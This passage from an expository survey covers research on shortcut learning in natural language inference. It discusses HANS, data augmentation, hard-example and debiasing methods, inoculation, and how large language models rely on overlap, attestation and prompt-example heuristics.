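MNLI has very few pairs on which word overlap gives the wrong answer, so an obvious remedy is to add more. McCoy and colleagues tried this after BERT and three other models failed on HANS. They used the thirty HANS templates to generate 30,000 new pairs, none of which appear in the test, and retrained each model on MNLI plus these pairs. The new pairs equaled about 8% of MNLI's training set.

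BERT then scored about 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

### Templates left out of training

BERT's perfect score could mean that it had learned to track who did what to whom, or only that it had memorized a label for each template. To find out, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, leaving out six of the thirty templates each time, and tested the models on the missing ones. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent on some of these, with an example of each:

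| Premise and hypothesis | Correct label | MNLI only | Other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | Non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
| "The lawyer near the actor saw the judges" / "The judges saw the actor" | Non-entailment | 25 | 97 |
| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | Non-entailment | 39 | 8 |
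| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | Non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | Entailment | 100 | 0 |
| "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" / "The senators ran" | Non-entailment | 49 | 100 |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" / "The banker ran" | Entailment | 100 | 3 |

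In the first row, BERT got every pair with swapped subject and object right, even though the added data contained no such pairs. It must have applied something it learned from the other templates.

The results on passive sentences suggest that BERT sometimes generalized crudely from the added examples. When the only passives in the added data were non-entailed, BERT labeled every entailed passive "non-entailment", although it had got them all right before. McCoy and colleagues think it may have learned to treat any pair with a passive premise as non-entailment. Something similar seems to have happened with "because" and "unless". Both templates were missing from the same training run, and BERT answered "non-entailment" to nearly every pair of either kind.

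Adding all 30,000 pairs also helped on the older test of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed comparisons rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because most HANS sentences are short, but a grammatical rule should not depend so heavily on sentence length.

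### Inverted sentences

Training on HANS templates and then testing on HANS leaves a lot of room for memorization. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, instead made their examples from ordinary MNLI sentences, and used far fewer of them. They wanted to decide between two explanations of BERT's failure:

- Under the missed connection hypothesis, BERT extracts the relevant grammar from a sentence but does not use it for inference, because few MNLI pairs show that it matters. A few examples of one construction should then be enough, and the improvement should spread to other constructions.
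- Under the representational inadequacy hypothesis, BERT's pretraining left out some of the necessary grammar. BERT would then have to learn how each construction affects inference from scratch, which should take more examples and produce little spread.

Both could be true, for different constructions.

Min and colleagues took MNLI hypotheses with a subject and an object, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", and swapped the two to get sentences such as "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They discarded the original premise, used the original hypothesis as the new premise and the swapped sentence as the new hypothesis, and labelled the pair neutral. Some of the swapped sentences were odd ("A lot of noise made the carriage"), and some of the labels were wrong, since if a buyer met a seller, the seller probably also met the buyer.

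They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and trained BERT 15 times with each number. For comparison they used 100 runs without added pairs. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% throughout. These are the average accuracies on HANS, in percent:

| HANS pairs | Correct label | None added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Non-entailment | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Lexical overlap | Entailment | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
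| Subsequence | Non-entailment | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| Subsequence | Entailment | 99 | 99 | 84 | 85 |
| Constituent | Non-entailment | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| Constituent | Entailment | 99 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| All | Both | 57 | 60 | 63 | 62 |

The abstract highlights the rise from 28% to 73%, and adding 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, was enough for most of it. With these added, BERT got every swapped pair right. But its accuracy on the entailed overlap pairs fell by 19 points, so its average on the overlap part rose only from 62% to 75%. In the subsequence part, the losses almost cancelled the gains. Accuracy on HANS as a whole rose by only five points.

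The results depended heavily on the form of the added pairs. When Min and colleagues kept the original MNLI premise and inverted the hypothesis, accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs was only 44%. This may be because the original premise usually also differs from the hypothesis in wording, so a model could learn to associate the label with those differences. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not improve accuracy over the baseline.

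### How far the improvement spread

Inversion was the only transformation in these added pairs, so progress on other constructions is evidence of spread. It's worth looking at both labels, because a model that simply answers "non-entailment" more often will also improve on the non-entailed pairs. The table compares no added pairs with 1,215:

| Construction | Non-entailed: before | After | Entailed: before | After |
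|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition | 41 | 89 | 100 | 86 |
| Relative clause | 33 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Conjunction | 45 | 81 | 83 | 66 |
| Passive | 1 | 13 | 100 | 67 |

The gains were much larger than the losses for prepositions and relative clauses, so BERT had become better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair. Min and colleagues take this as support for the missed connection hypothesis.

After the extra training, BERT was more likely to accept a wrong conclusion than a right one on the passives, accepting 87% of the non-entailed pairs and 67% of the entailed ones. It would produce this pattern if it had learned to reject a hypothesis when a noun moves from after the verb to before it. That rule would work well in active sentences, where it would reject "The artist mentioned the senators" and the wrong hypotheses in the three other active constructions that improved. It would fail on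 the passives because "The tourists supported the authors" moves the tourists to the other side of the verb without changing who supported whom.

This is only one possible reading, and it does not explain why accuracy also fell on the entailed conjunctions, where no noun changes sides. A rule of this kind uses word order, which the lexical overlap heuristic ignores, but it would still fall short of the intended rule.

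Adding 1,215 training pairs based on passives did not help BERT, which got only 1% of the non-entailed passives in HANS right. However, the added pairs had an active premise and a passive hypothesis, while the HANS pairs have a passive premise and an active hypothesis. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may fail on passives because it represents them inadequately, and that it may need many more examples of them. BERT did solve the HANS passives after training on entailed and non-entailed examples from the same templates, so it can at least learn to tell those two patterns apart.

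### The hard-example model

Lu and Datta doubted that added pairs like these teach BERT to use word order. They trained an augmented model on MNLI plus inverted sentences and compared it with the original model and a hard-example model.

The third model comes from Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*. Their method adds no new sentences. They first train a bag-of-words model on MNLI and record the 63,390 pairs (about 16% of the training set) that it never learns, or learns and later gets wrong. Then they fine-tune BERT on all of MNLI, and finally on the recorded pairs alone with a smaller learning rate.

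Over five runs, this raised BERT's average HANS score from 62.9% to 70.5%, while its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. Extra training on 63,390 random pairs raised the HANS score to only 63.6%, so the gain came from the choice of pairs.

The hard pairs reverse the usual link between overlap and entailment. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured overlap as the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Across MNLI, overlap averages 0.33 for entailed pairs and 0.22 for the rest, but among the hard pairs the averages are 0.26 and 0.30. The final stage of training therefore discourages the overlap shortcut, as adding inverted sentences does, but it uses MNLI's own sentences and a mixture of labels.

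### What the attributions add

Lu and Datta measured the three models with OSV, which scores each word's presence separately from its position. The table gives the sums of these scores, averaged over the HANS templates of each kind. Positive scores push towards entailment:

| Model | HANS accuracy | Non-entailed: occurrence | Non-entailed: order | Entailed: occurrence | Entailed: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
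| Original | 58% | +1.01 | −0.60 | +1.26 | −0.37 |
| Augmented | 67% | +0.36 | −0.58 | +0.85 | −0.09 |
| Hard-example | 72% | +0.37 | −0.69 | +0.89 | −0.22 |

They base their argument on the non-entailed templates, where augmentation cut the push from shared words by almost two thirds but left the order score about the same. They conclude that the augmented model linked overlap to entailment less strongly but had not learned to rely more on order. They consider the hard-example model more conceptually sound because its order score grew by 15%.

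The contrast was sharper on the template that swaps subject and object. The augmented model got all of these pairs right, but its order scores had not changed. Its occurrence scores had turned negative, so the presence of the words now counted against entailment. The hard-example model's order scores almost doubled, while its occurrence scores stayed positive. Ordinary Shapley values were the same for both models, so they would not have shown this difference.

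Across all the non-entailed templates, however, the two retrained models look very similar. In the hard-example model, the total score fell by 0.73, from +0.41 to −0.32. The occurrence features account for 0.64 of that drop and the order features for 0.09. By Lu and Datta's own measure, this model also improved mainly by relying less on shared words.

The two retrained models differ by 0.11 in the order score, which could easily be chance because the comparison is between two single models. Lu and Datta give no spread over training runs for these scores, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues report a spread only for accuracy.

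The entailed templates complicate the argument further. The difference between a model's order scores on the entailed and non-entailed templates roughly indicates how much order helps the model tell them apart. This difference is 0.23 in the original model, 0.49 in the augmented model and 0.47 in the hard-example model. By this measure, augmentation about doubled BERT's use of order, and the hard-example method did no better. There is no clear reason to judge the methods on the non-entailed templates alone.

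Lu and Datta acknowledge that the hard-example model looks less sensitive to order than the augmented model on the entailed templates. They suggest that overfitting could also explain this difference, because the augmented model may have learned only that overlapping words in corresponding places do not guarantee entailment. They may be right, but a model that had learned something about order could also produce these scores.

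### A shift in the threshold

Both methods might raise accuracy without teaching BERT anything new about the sentences. A classifier with two labels labels a pair "entailment" when its entailment score exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. Suppose entailed HANS pairs score 0.99 and non-entailed ones score 0.95. The classifier will label them all "entailment" and get half right, although a threshold of 0.97 would separate them perfectly.

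Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that ordinary BERT could distinguish entailed from non-entailed HANS pairs, but only with a very high threshold. Training on hard examples lowered the best threshold to 0.5. Lu and Datta criticize the augmented model for shifting its decision boundary instead of truly learning word order, but a shift also seems to explain at least part of the hard-example model's gain.

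A fairer comparison would use a measure that does not depend on the threshold, such as how often a random entailed pair scores higher than a random non-entailed one. If this figure stayed the same after retraining, the model would be no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

### Sentences paired with themselves

Lu and Datta's best evidence against the augmented model comes from a test that does not use Shapley values. They made this test, HANS*, by replacing every hypothesis in HANS with a copy of its premise, so "The doctors visited the lawyers" is paired with itself. A sentence always implies itself, so the right answer is always entailment. The original model scored 100%, the hard-example model 94% and the augmented model 64%.

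The augmented model classified more than a third of sentences as not entailing themselves. This is wrong by any reasonable account of inference, but evaluation on MNLI and HANS had not revealed it. The likely cause is that inverted pairs have complete word overlap and are always labeled non-entailment. A model can fit them partly by learning that short pairs with identical words are not entailments, whatever the word order.

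One result from Min and colleagues supports this explanation. They also tried a mixed set of 405 pairs, half of them inverted sentences and half based on passives. Some of the passive pairs were entailments, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos are contained by the small collection". With the mixed set, BERT got 92% of the entailed overlap pairs in HANS right, compared with 77% after the same number of inverted pairs. Its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs was only seven points lower. Adding some pairs of identical sentences labelled as entailments would be an even more direct remedy.

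The augmented model's overall score of 64% on HANS* does not prove that it ignored word order. The model rejected every swapped pair in HANS, so if it ignored order, it would also reject each of those premises when paired with itself. These identical pairs make up only a small part of HANS*, so the overall score can't show whether the model rejected them. A separate score for them would be more informative.

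A high score on HANS* doesn't show that a model is sound either. The original model scored 100%, but it would have done so just by accepting every pair with high overlap. Judging soundness requires both tests, and the hard-example model has the best combination of scores.

### Unlearning one rule without learning another

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, had already proposed that counterexamples may remove a shortcut without teaching the intended rule. They tested this with a small LSTM on number sequences like those Lovering and colleagues later used, again with the number 2 as the shortcut. The intended feature ranged in difficulty from the presence of the number 1 to two identical adjacent numbers anywhere in the sequence.

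The 200,000 initial training sequences contained either both features or neither, so the network could use either one. Jha and colleagues then added varying numbers of sequences with only one of them. The four kinds of sequence have rough counterparts in inference:

| Features present | Label | Counterpart in inference |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | Entailed pair with full word overlap |
| Shortcut only | 0 | Non-entailed pair with full overlap |
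| Intended feature only | 1 | Entailed pair without full overlap |
| Neither | 0 | Non-entailed pair without full overlap |

Most data augmentation for natural language inference adds non-entailed pairs with high word overlap, because templates can produce them easily. Entailed pairs with little overlap usually need human writers.

Across 1,191 trained networks, adding sequences with only the shortcut feature clearly improved accuracy on new sequences of that kind. On average, it had no significant effect on accuracy for sequences with only the intended feature. It helped slightly with the three easier intended features but not with the hardest, identical neighbours. When shortcut-only sequences were as common as those with both features, the network largely stopped using the number 2 as a shortcut, but even then it did not use identical neighbours as it should.

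Adding a few examples could also move the network from one crude rule to another. When Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 sequences with only the intended feature, or 1% of the data, accuracy on such sequences rose, but accuracy on sequences with neither feature stayed flat or fell. The network seemed to be moving from "no 2 means label 0" towards "no 2 means label 1", which doesn't depend on the intended feature. Accuracy rose on all four kinds of sequence together only when they added more examples.

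In another setting, where about 1% of the training data had only the intended feature, adding shortcut-only sequences sometimes made the network perform worse on the test. Jha and colleagues suspect that it had switched to features that worked in training but not on the test, such as particular pairs of numbers.

The augmented BERT partly fits this account. It improved on non-entailed pairs with full overlap but got worse on entailed ones, which would happen if it had partly replaced "overlap means entailment" with "overlap means non-entailment". Jha and colleagues warn that testing a model only on the kind of example added to its training data will overstate the benefit.

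BERT also did better than the toy study might suggest, since its improvement spread to prepositions and relative clauses. It has two advantages over the small LSTM. Pretraining has already made information about subjects and objects fairly easy to extract, and MNLI contains many entailments without full overlap. Augmentation was useless in the toy study because such examples were missing. Jha and colleagues say that their results may not hold for large pretrained models, and that real language never has just one shortcut and one intended feature.

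### Inoculation

If a small dose of training is enough to solve a challenge set, the cause of the original failure may lie in the data. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this idea into a test. They take a trained model, continue its training on a few examples from the challenge set, and measure it again on both the original test and the challenge test. They distinguish three outcomes:

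1. The model keeps its original accuracy and closes the gap on the challenge set, which suggests that its training data lacked variety.
2. Neither score changes, which suggests a weakness in the model itself.
3. The original score falls, which suggests that the two datasets conflict in some way.

They applied this to models older than BERT, using challenge sets made by altering MNLI pairs. One set, which they call the word overlap test, appends "and true is true" to the hypothesis. ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set, to close over 90% of the gap. More training hardly helped with misspelled words.

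A model can close the gap on the "and true is true" test by learning to ignore the phrase, which adds nothing to the meaning of a hypothesis. Closing the gap therefore does not show that the model has learned a linguistic rule. Decomposable Attention also closed it, and cannot have used word order to do so because it is a bag-of-words model. The same model failed on HANS even after 30,000 added examples, so HANS is the better test of word order.

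ESIM closed the whole performance gap on a test of numerical reasoning after training on 100 examples, but it then did much worse on MNLI. The gain is even weaker evidence that the model learned the intended rule because the test had its own shortcuts. The phrases "more than" or "less than" appeared in 35% of its hypotheses, and 95% of those hypotheses were neutral, so three simple rules were enough to score over 80%. Liu and colleagues suspect that models also learned a shortcut on a reading test that put a misleading sentence at the end of each passage, by exploiting the sentence's fixed position.

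*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes the third outcome in a larger model, a RoBERTa model that judged statements about tables. After further training on 100 to 300 altered examples, the model improved on the altered examples but did worse on the original tests.

### Counterfactual edits

Templates and automatic inversions produce narrow sets of examples. Counterfactual augmentation is meant to add variety by having people edit existing examples just enough to change the correct label. An annotator might turn a caption-based pair into a contradiction by changing a single word. Because most of the text stays the same, the model should have to learn which difference matters.

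The results are mixed. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, 2020) compared models trained on counterfactually augmented SNLI data with models trained on ordinary SNLI data of similar size. The models trained on augmented data did not generalize better, and were sometimes less robust on challenge examples. Controlling for size matters because the effort spent collecting edited examples could go into collecting new ones instead.

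In *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference*, Yang, Hwang and So (2024) automatically generated counterfactual pairs for each label and added contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar vectors to examples with the same label and different vectors to examples with different labels. This improved performance on both counterfactually edited data and general inference datasets.

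The training data for Huang's models simply included edited examples, whereas contrastive learning makes the model directly compare similar examples with different labels. That could explain why contrastive learning did better, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Language models can now write such edits easily. For example, GPT-4o rewrote MNLI pairs for UNMASK, though those edits left the correct label unchanged and were used to test classifiers rather than train them. Training on edits that change the label is riskier because the new label also has to be right. The wrong labels among the inverted sentences did not visibly reduce MNLI accuracy, but there were at most 1,215 inverted sentences.

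### Debiased models that still encode overlap

Many researchers leave the training sentences alone and change how much each one counts. In a typical method, a weak model first learns the shortcut. The main model then gives less weight to examples that the weak model gets right. One version, called debiased focal loss, uses the training error

−(1 − p_b)^γ · log p_m,

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct label, and γ sets the strength. If γ is 2, an example with p_b = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01 and one with p_b = 0.3 has a weight of 0.49, so the second counts 49 times as much.

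Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, asked whether such methods remove the shortcut from a model's internal vectors. They trained a simple linear classifier, known as a probe, to tell from BERT's vector for a sentence pair whether every word of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise. They then computed a compression score, the number of bits needed to transmit the answers without the vectors divided by the number needed with them. A score of 1 means that the vectors are no help. These are some of their averages over five runs:

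| Model | Compression score for overlap | Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT fine-tuned on MNLI | 3.2 | 39% |
| Product of experts, with a hand-designed weak model | 4.0 | 65% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53% |
| Debiased focal loss, with a very small BERT as weak model | 4.8 | 75% |

Overlap was easier to extract from every debiased model in the table than from the ordinarily fine-tuned model, and the debiased model with the best HANS accuracy also had the highest compression score. The two measures didn't rank all the models the same way, since confidence regularization encoded overlap more strongly than product of experts but did worse on HANS.

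Mendelson and Belinkov call the result counter-intuitive. It rules out the idea that these methods work by erasing the shortcut, but it is weak evidence on whether the models are sound, because a probe can find information that the model's own classifier does not use. A sound model should also represent overlap, since matching words are usually necessary for entailment and a model may need to detect high overlap to discount it. These methods add no examples, so the result also does not show what augmentation does to BERT's vectors.

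### Better scores with more bias

A rise in out-of-distribution accuracy is not good evidence that a model has dropped a shortcut if the shortcut also works on the new test data. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Think Twice* with question-answering models trained on SQuAD. They examined seven suspected shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they split the test questions into those where it should help and those where it should not. The difference in accuracy between the two groups measures how much a model depends on the shortcut. They calculated this difference between the nearest edges of the two groups' confidence intervals, so that chance alone would rarely produce a large difference.

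One study applied three debiasing methods to BERT, targeting one shortcut at a time. Confidence regularization aimed at the distance between question words and the answer raised the average F1 score on three other datasets by 2.8 points, but it also increased dependence on that shortcut by 1.1 points. When the target was the number of words shared by the question and the passage, the average F1 score rose by about 1.5 points and dependence rose by 0.9 points.

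Repeating examples from the rarer group was the only method that consistently lowered dependence, but it also slightly lowered the average score on the other datasets. Anyone comparing only those scores would have preferred confidence regularization.

Mikula and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that the datasets share. Each shortcut a model learned from SQuAD also appeared in a model trained on at least one other dataset, and a model trained on TriviaQA depended on all of them more heavily. They point out that their measure can fall because a model has become worse on the easier group, so it is meaningful only alongside ordinary accuracy. Some of the difference may also be natural, since questions with long answers are harder for people too.

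Half of the pairs in HANS contradict the word-overlap shortcut, so a model that relies on it will get those pairs wrong. HANS does not rule out other crude rules, such as the one the augmented model seems to have applied to sentences paired with themselves.

### Mixing the vectors of examples

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, argue that earlier remedies, including augmentation, mainly improve the classification layer on top of a model and do not change its vectors for the better. Their alternative, InterpoLL, works on the vectors directly. A small model first sorts the training examples into those it gets right, which probably fit the shortcuts, and those it gets wrong. During training, the main model's vector for each example of the first kind becomes

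z_i = (1 − λ) f(x_i) + λ f(x_j),

where f(x_i) is the usual vector for the example, x_j is a random example of the second kind with the same label, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. An entailed pair with high overlap thus takes on some of the features of an entailed pair that the small model got wrong. The label stays the same, so overlap becomes less useful for predicting it.

Over five runs, InterpoLL raised BERT's average HANS score from 62.4% to 75.6% and lowered its MNLI accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.6%. The best of the nine earlier methods it was compared with scored 72.5% on HANS. InterpoLL also improved accuracy on a set of altered MNLI pairs from 62.9% to 66.5%, while most of the earlier methods gained little or nothing there. The hard-example method had also brought no improvement on tests of that kind. InterpoLL raised the HANS score of a larger model, a T5 with three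 billion weights, from 78.9% to 84.5%.

The criticism of earlier methods matters less if the missed connection hypothesis is right. If BERT's vectors already contain the relevant grammar, it may need only a better classification layer. Changing the vectors could help more with passives, where BERT may lack part of the grammar. An overall HANS score cannot show whether InterpoLL helped with passives, because that requires separate scores for the entailed and non-entailed ones. A test on identical sentences would show whether the gain came with the same drawback as in the augmented model.

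## Shortcuts in large language models

BERT learned inference from one dataset, so researchers could count the training pairs that supported each shortcut. People usually give a large language model its task in a prompt, with an instruction and perhaps a few worked examples, without training it further for that task. A shortcut can then come from the pretraining text, from instruction tuning (training on many tasks phrased as instructions), or from the examples in the prompt. Companies rarely publish the training data for the leading models, so outsiders can't count the pairs that support or contradict a shortcut.

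The training data may also contain the HANS test itself, which has been public, with its labels, since 2019. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google's chatbot Bard generated a statement that it had seen datasets like HANS. Chatbots' statements about their own training are unreliable, but nobody can rule out that HANS was in the training data.

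Examples in the prompt can also leak information about the test. An early HANS experiment in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) took its prompt examples from HANS's training set, which uses the same templates as the test set. BERT scored nearly perfectly on HANS after training on such pairs, so a good score with these prompts would be weak evidence that the model had learned a general rule.

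### HANS with prompts

Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their eight prompt examples from MNLI. They tested ten models on 600 HANS pairs, with 100 for each combination of heuristic and label. They also tried chain-of-thought prompts, in which the examples include written reasoning and the model has to reason before it answers. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | Entailed | Non-entailed | Entailed, with reasoning | Non-entailed, with reasoning |
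|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56 | 82 | 99 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92 | 81 | 97 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72 | 91 | 97 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 97 | 70 | 100 | 48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 39 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 64 | 97 | 58 |
| PaLM | 98 | 60 | 99 | 55 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 39 | 100 | 46 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 94 | 68 | 98 | 51 |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 89 | 69 | 68 | 79 |

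Without reasoning, every model did far better on the non-entailed pairs than the original BERT, which got about 12% of them right. Most still did much better on the entailed pairs, as the heuristics predict. Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with instruction tuning, scored 21 points lower than PaLM on the non-entailed pairs. Instruction tuning may therefore have strengthened the shortcut, perhaps because it often includes inference data written by crowdworkers. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8% and 9%, probably because it failed to answer in the expected form.

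Mueller and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting can make models rely more on the heuristics. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a set of tests that includes all three parts of HANS. The table gives some of their results in percent, with the entailed pairs averaged over the three parts:

| Model and prompt | MNLI | Entailed | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
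|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, instruction only | 85.6 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, told to reason | 81.3 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 61.3 | 94.0 |
| Gemini-Pro, instruction only | 76.2 | 82.6 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| Gemini-Pro, told to reason | 72.7 | 69.6 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, instruction only | 56.7 | 65.2 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, three examples | 61.7 | 93.8 | 38.7 | 23.3 | 9.3 |
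| Llama 2 (13B), instruction only | 54.3 | 98.2 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 (13B), told to reason | 56.3 | 55.4 | 74.6 | 56.8 | 41.7 |

One of their main examples of the benefit of reasoning is Llama 2's rise from 0.8% to 41.7% on the non-entailed constituent pairs. But the model also lost 43 points on the entailed pairs. Its average over both labels fell from 57.3% to 56.5%, so it had only become less inclined to answer "entailment". Reasoning did not change GPT-4's average and lowered Gemini-Pro's by about four points.

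The shortcut can also appear in a model's written reasoning. One HANS example paired the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" with the hypothesis that the professor recommended the bankers. Gemini-Pro wrote in its analysis that the hypothesis simply restated the premise, although the manager recommended them in the premise.

The three MNLI examples in GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompt raised its MNLI score by five points but made it much more likely to label any HANS pair as entailment. Yuan and colleagues also report that larger Llama 2 models relied more on shortcuts. This was true on HANS when the prompt included three examples: accuracy on the non-entailed pairs fell from 56% for the smallest model to 3% for the largest. When the prompt contained only the instruction, the largest model did best.

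With both prompts in the table, GPT-4 rejected all the non-entailed pairs in the lexical overlap part, including the pairs with swapped subjects and objects that BERT failed on. It had evidently not memorized all of HANS, since it missed a quarter of the non-entailed subsequence pairs. Unfamiliar constructions, which Joshi and colleagues warn about, may explain some of those errors, but this explanation is less plausible for a model pretrained on a large part of the web.

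With the instruction alone, GPT-4 averaged 84.5% on the non-entailed pairs here, compared with 64% in the earlier study, so the prompt and the model version matter a great deal. The models in both tables date from 2023 or earlier, and companies have since replaced them with models trained to reason at length. We therefore can't assume from these scores that the models of 2026 fail in the same way.

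### Negation and style

Yuan and colleagues also altered ordinary MNLI pairs in ways meant to leave the label unchanged. Adding phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%. The model predicted contradiction more often, the label that crowdworkers' hypotheses tend to have when they contain negation. Its accuracy was 67.4% when repeated phrases such as "and red is red" were added at various places in a pair, and 70.0% when another model had rewritten the premises in biblical English.

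These results suggest that the models were fragile, but they are less clear evidence of shortcuts than the HANS results. One of the added phrases, "and history never change", is not a logical truth, and the biblical rewriting may have altered the meaning of some premises. A model that answers "neutral" because the premise never mentions colours is applying the labels too strictly rather than using negation as a cue.

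### Facts that override the premise

HANS can't show whether a model accepts a hypothesis because it learned in training that the hypothesis is true, since HANS sentences are about unnamed people, such as a lawyer who visited some doctors. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this with statements about named things. They call the tendency attestation bias, because the training text probably attests the hypothesis.

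They first asked each model whether the hypothesis on its own was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the premise with one that should not imply the hypothesis. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. About a tenth of the new premises did imply the hypothesis by accident. GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the new pairs when it had judged the hypothesis true, compared with 18.8% when it had not. LLaMA-65B and PaLM were also about twice as likely to make this error with hypotheses they had judged true. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely changed the gap.

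Names seem to prompt language models to recall memorized text. "India exports tons of rice" implies "India exports rice", and the same inference holds for any country and food. But when McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with others of the same type, the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognized fell from 92.3% to 66.5% with rare names and to 55.3% with common ones.

Finally, the researchers split the pairs into those where the bias gives the right answer and those where it gives the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second. GPT-4 also did worse on the second group, though they tested it less thoroughly.

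The models were also biased towards predicting entailment when the premise's verb phrase was rarer than the hypothesis's. This often gives the right answer, because a specific word tends to be rarer than the general word it implies, as "sprinting" is rarer than "running". With the names hidden, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly judge that a random premise entailed the hypothesis if the premise's verb phrase was the rarer one.

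LLaMA and PaLM showed both biases without instruction tuning, so the biases probably come from pretraining. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares attestation bias with the hypothesis-only baseline of Poliak and colleagues. Both ignore the premise, but the baseline relies on the habits of the people who wrote a dataset, while attestation bias relies on facts about the world. Balancing an inference dataset would therefore do little to remove attestation bias.

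Using known facts is appropriate for answering a general question, but it is a shortcut when the task is to determine what a particular text implies. For instance, if an employee asks what their company's rulebook allows, an answer based on what most companies allow could be wrong.

### Shortcuts in the prompt's examples

A few examples in a prompt can fit more than one rule. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the prompt examples with one label, and then to test items with a different label. A model that had linked the trigger to the first label would get these items wrong.

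With four examples in the prompt, the text generator OPT-13B normally classified 96.0% of film reviews correctly. The trigger sentence lowered its accuracy to 62.3%, and a single common word lowered it to 75.4%. Adding triggers only to the prompts changed accuracy by at most 6.4 points, so the triggers had not simply confused the models. Even one trigger among eight examples caused a large drop, and a Shakespearean or biblical style also worked as a trigger.

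Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use such shortcuts, but the evidence is mixed. The smallest GPT-2 model's accuracy on film reviews fell by at most about eight points, but it had started at about 50%, no better than guessing. On product reviews, the trigger sentence lowered OPT-13B's accuracy by 35 points and the much smaller OPT-2.7B's by 59.

It is also debatable whether the models did anything wrong. The examples were their only explanation of the task, and the rule "reviews that end with this sentence are negative" fits those examples. A person would dismiss the rule because people know what such tasks are usually about. The GPT-2 and OPT models had no instruction tuning, and a clear instruction might have removed the ambiguity.

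Mueller and colleagues created a similar ambiguity where English grammar determines which rule is right. Their examples turned statements into questions by moving "have" or "has" to the front. In every example, the verb that moved was both the main one and the first in the statement. They then tested sentences such as "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where the first "have" belongs to a relative clause.

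Most of the models did well on new sentences like the examples, but their results on harder sentences varied widely. Models pretrained on more computer code tended to do better. The researchers suggest that models may learn to detect hierarchy in sentences from the nested structures in code.

### Sentence patterns and subject domains

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) examined a shortcut based on grammar rather than on particular words or facts. In instruction data, questions on one subject often all follow the same few grammatical patterns. A model could therefore learn to recognize the subject from the pattern and answer on that basis, regardless of what the question means.

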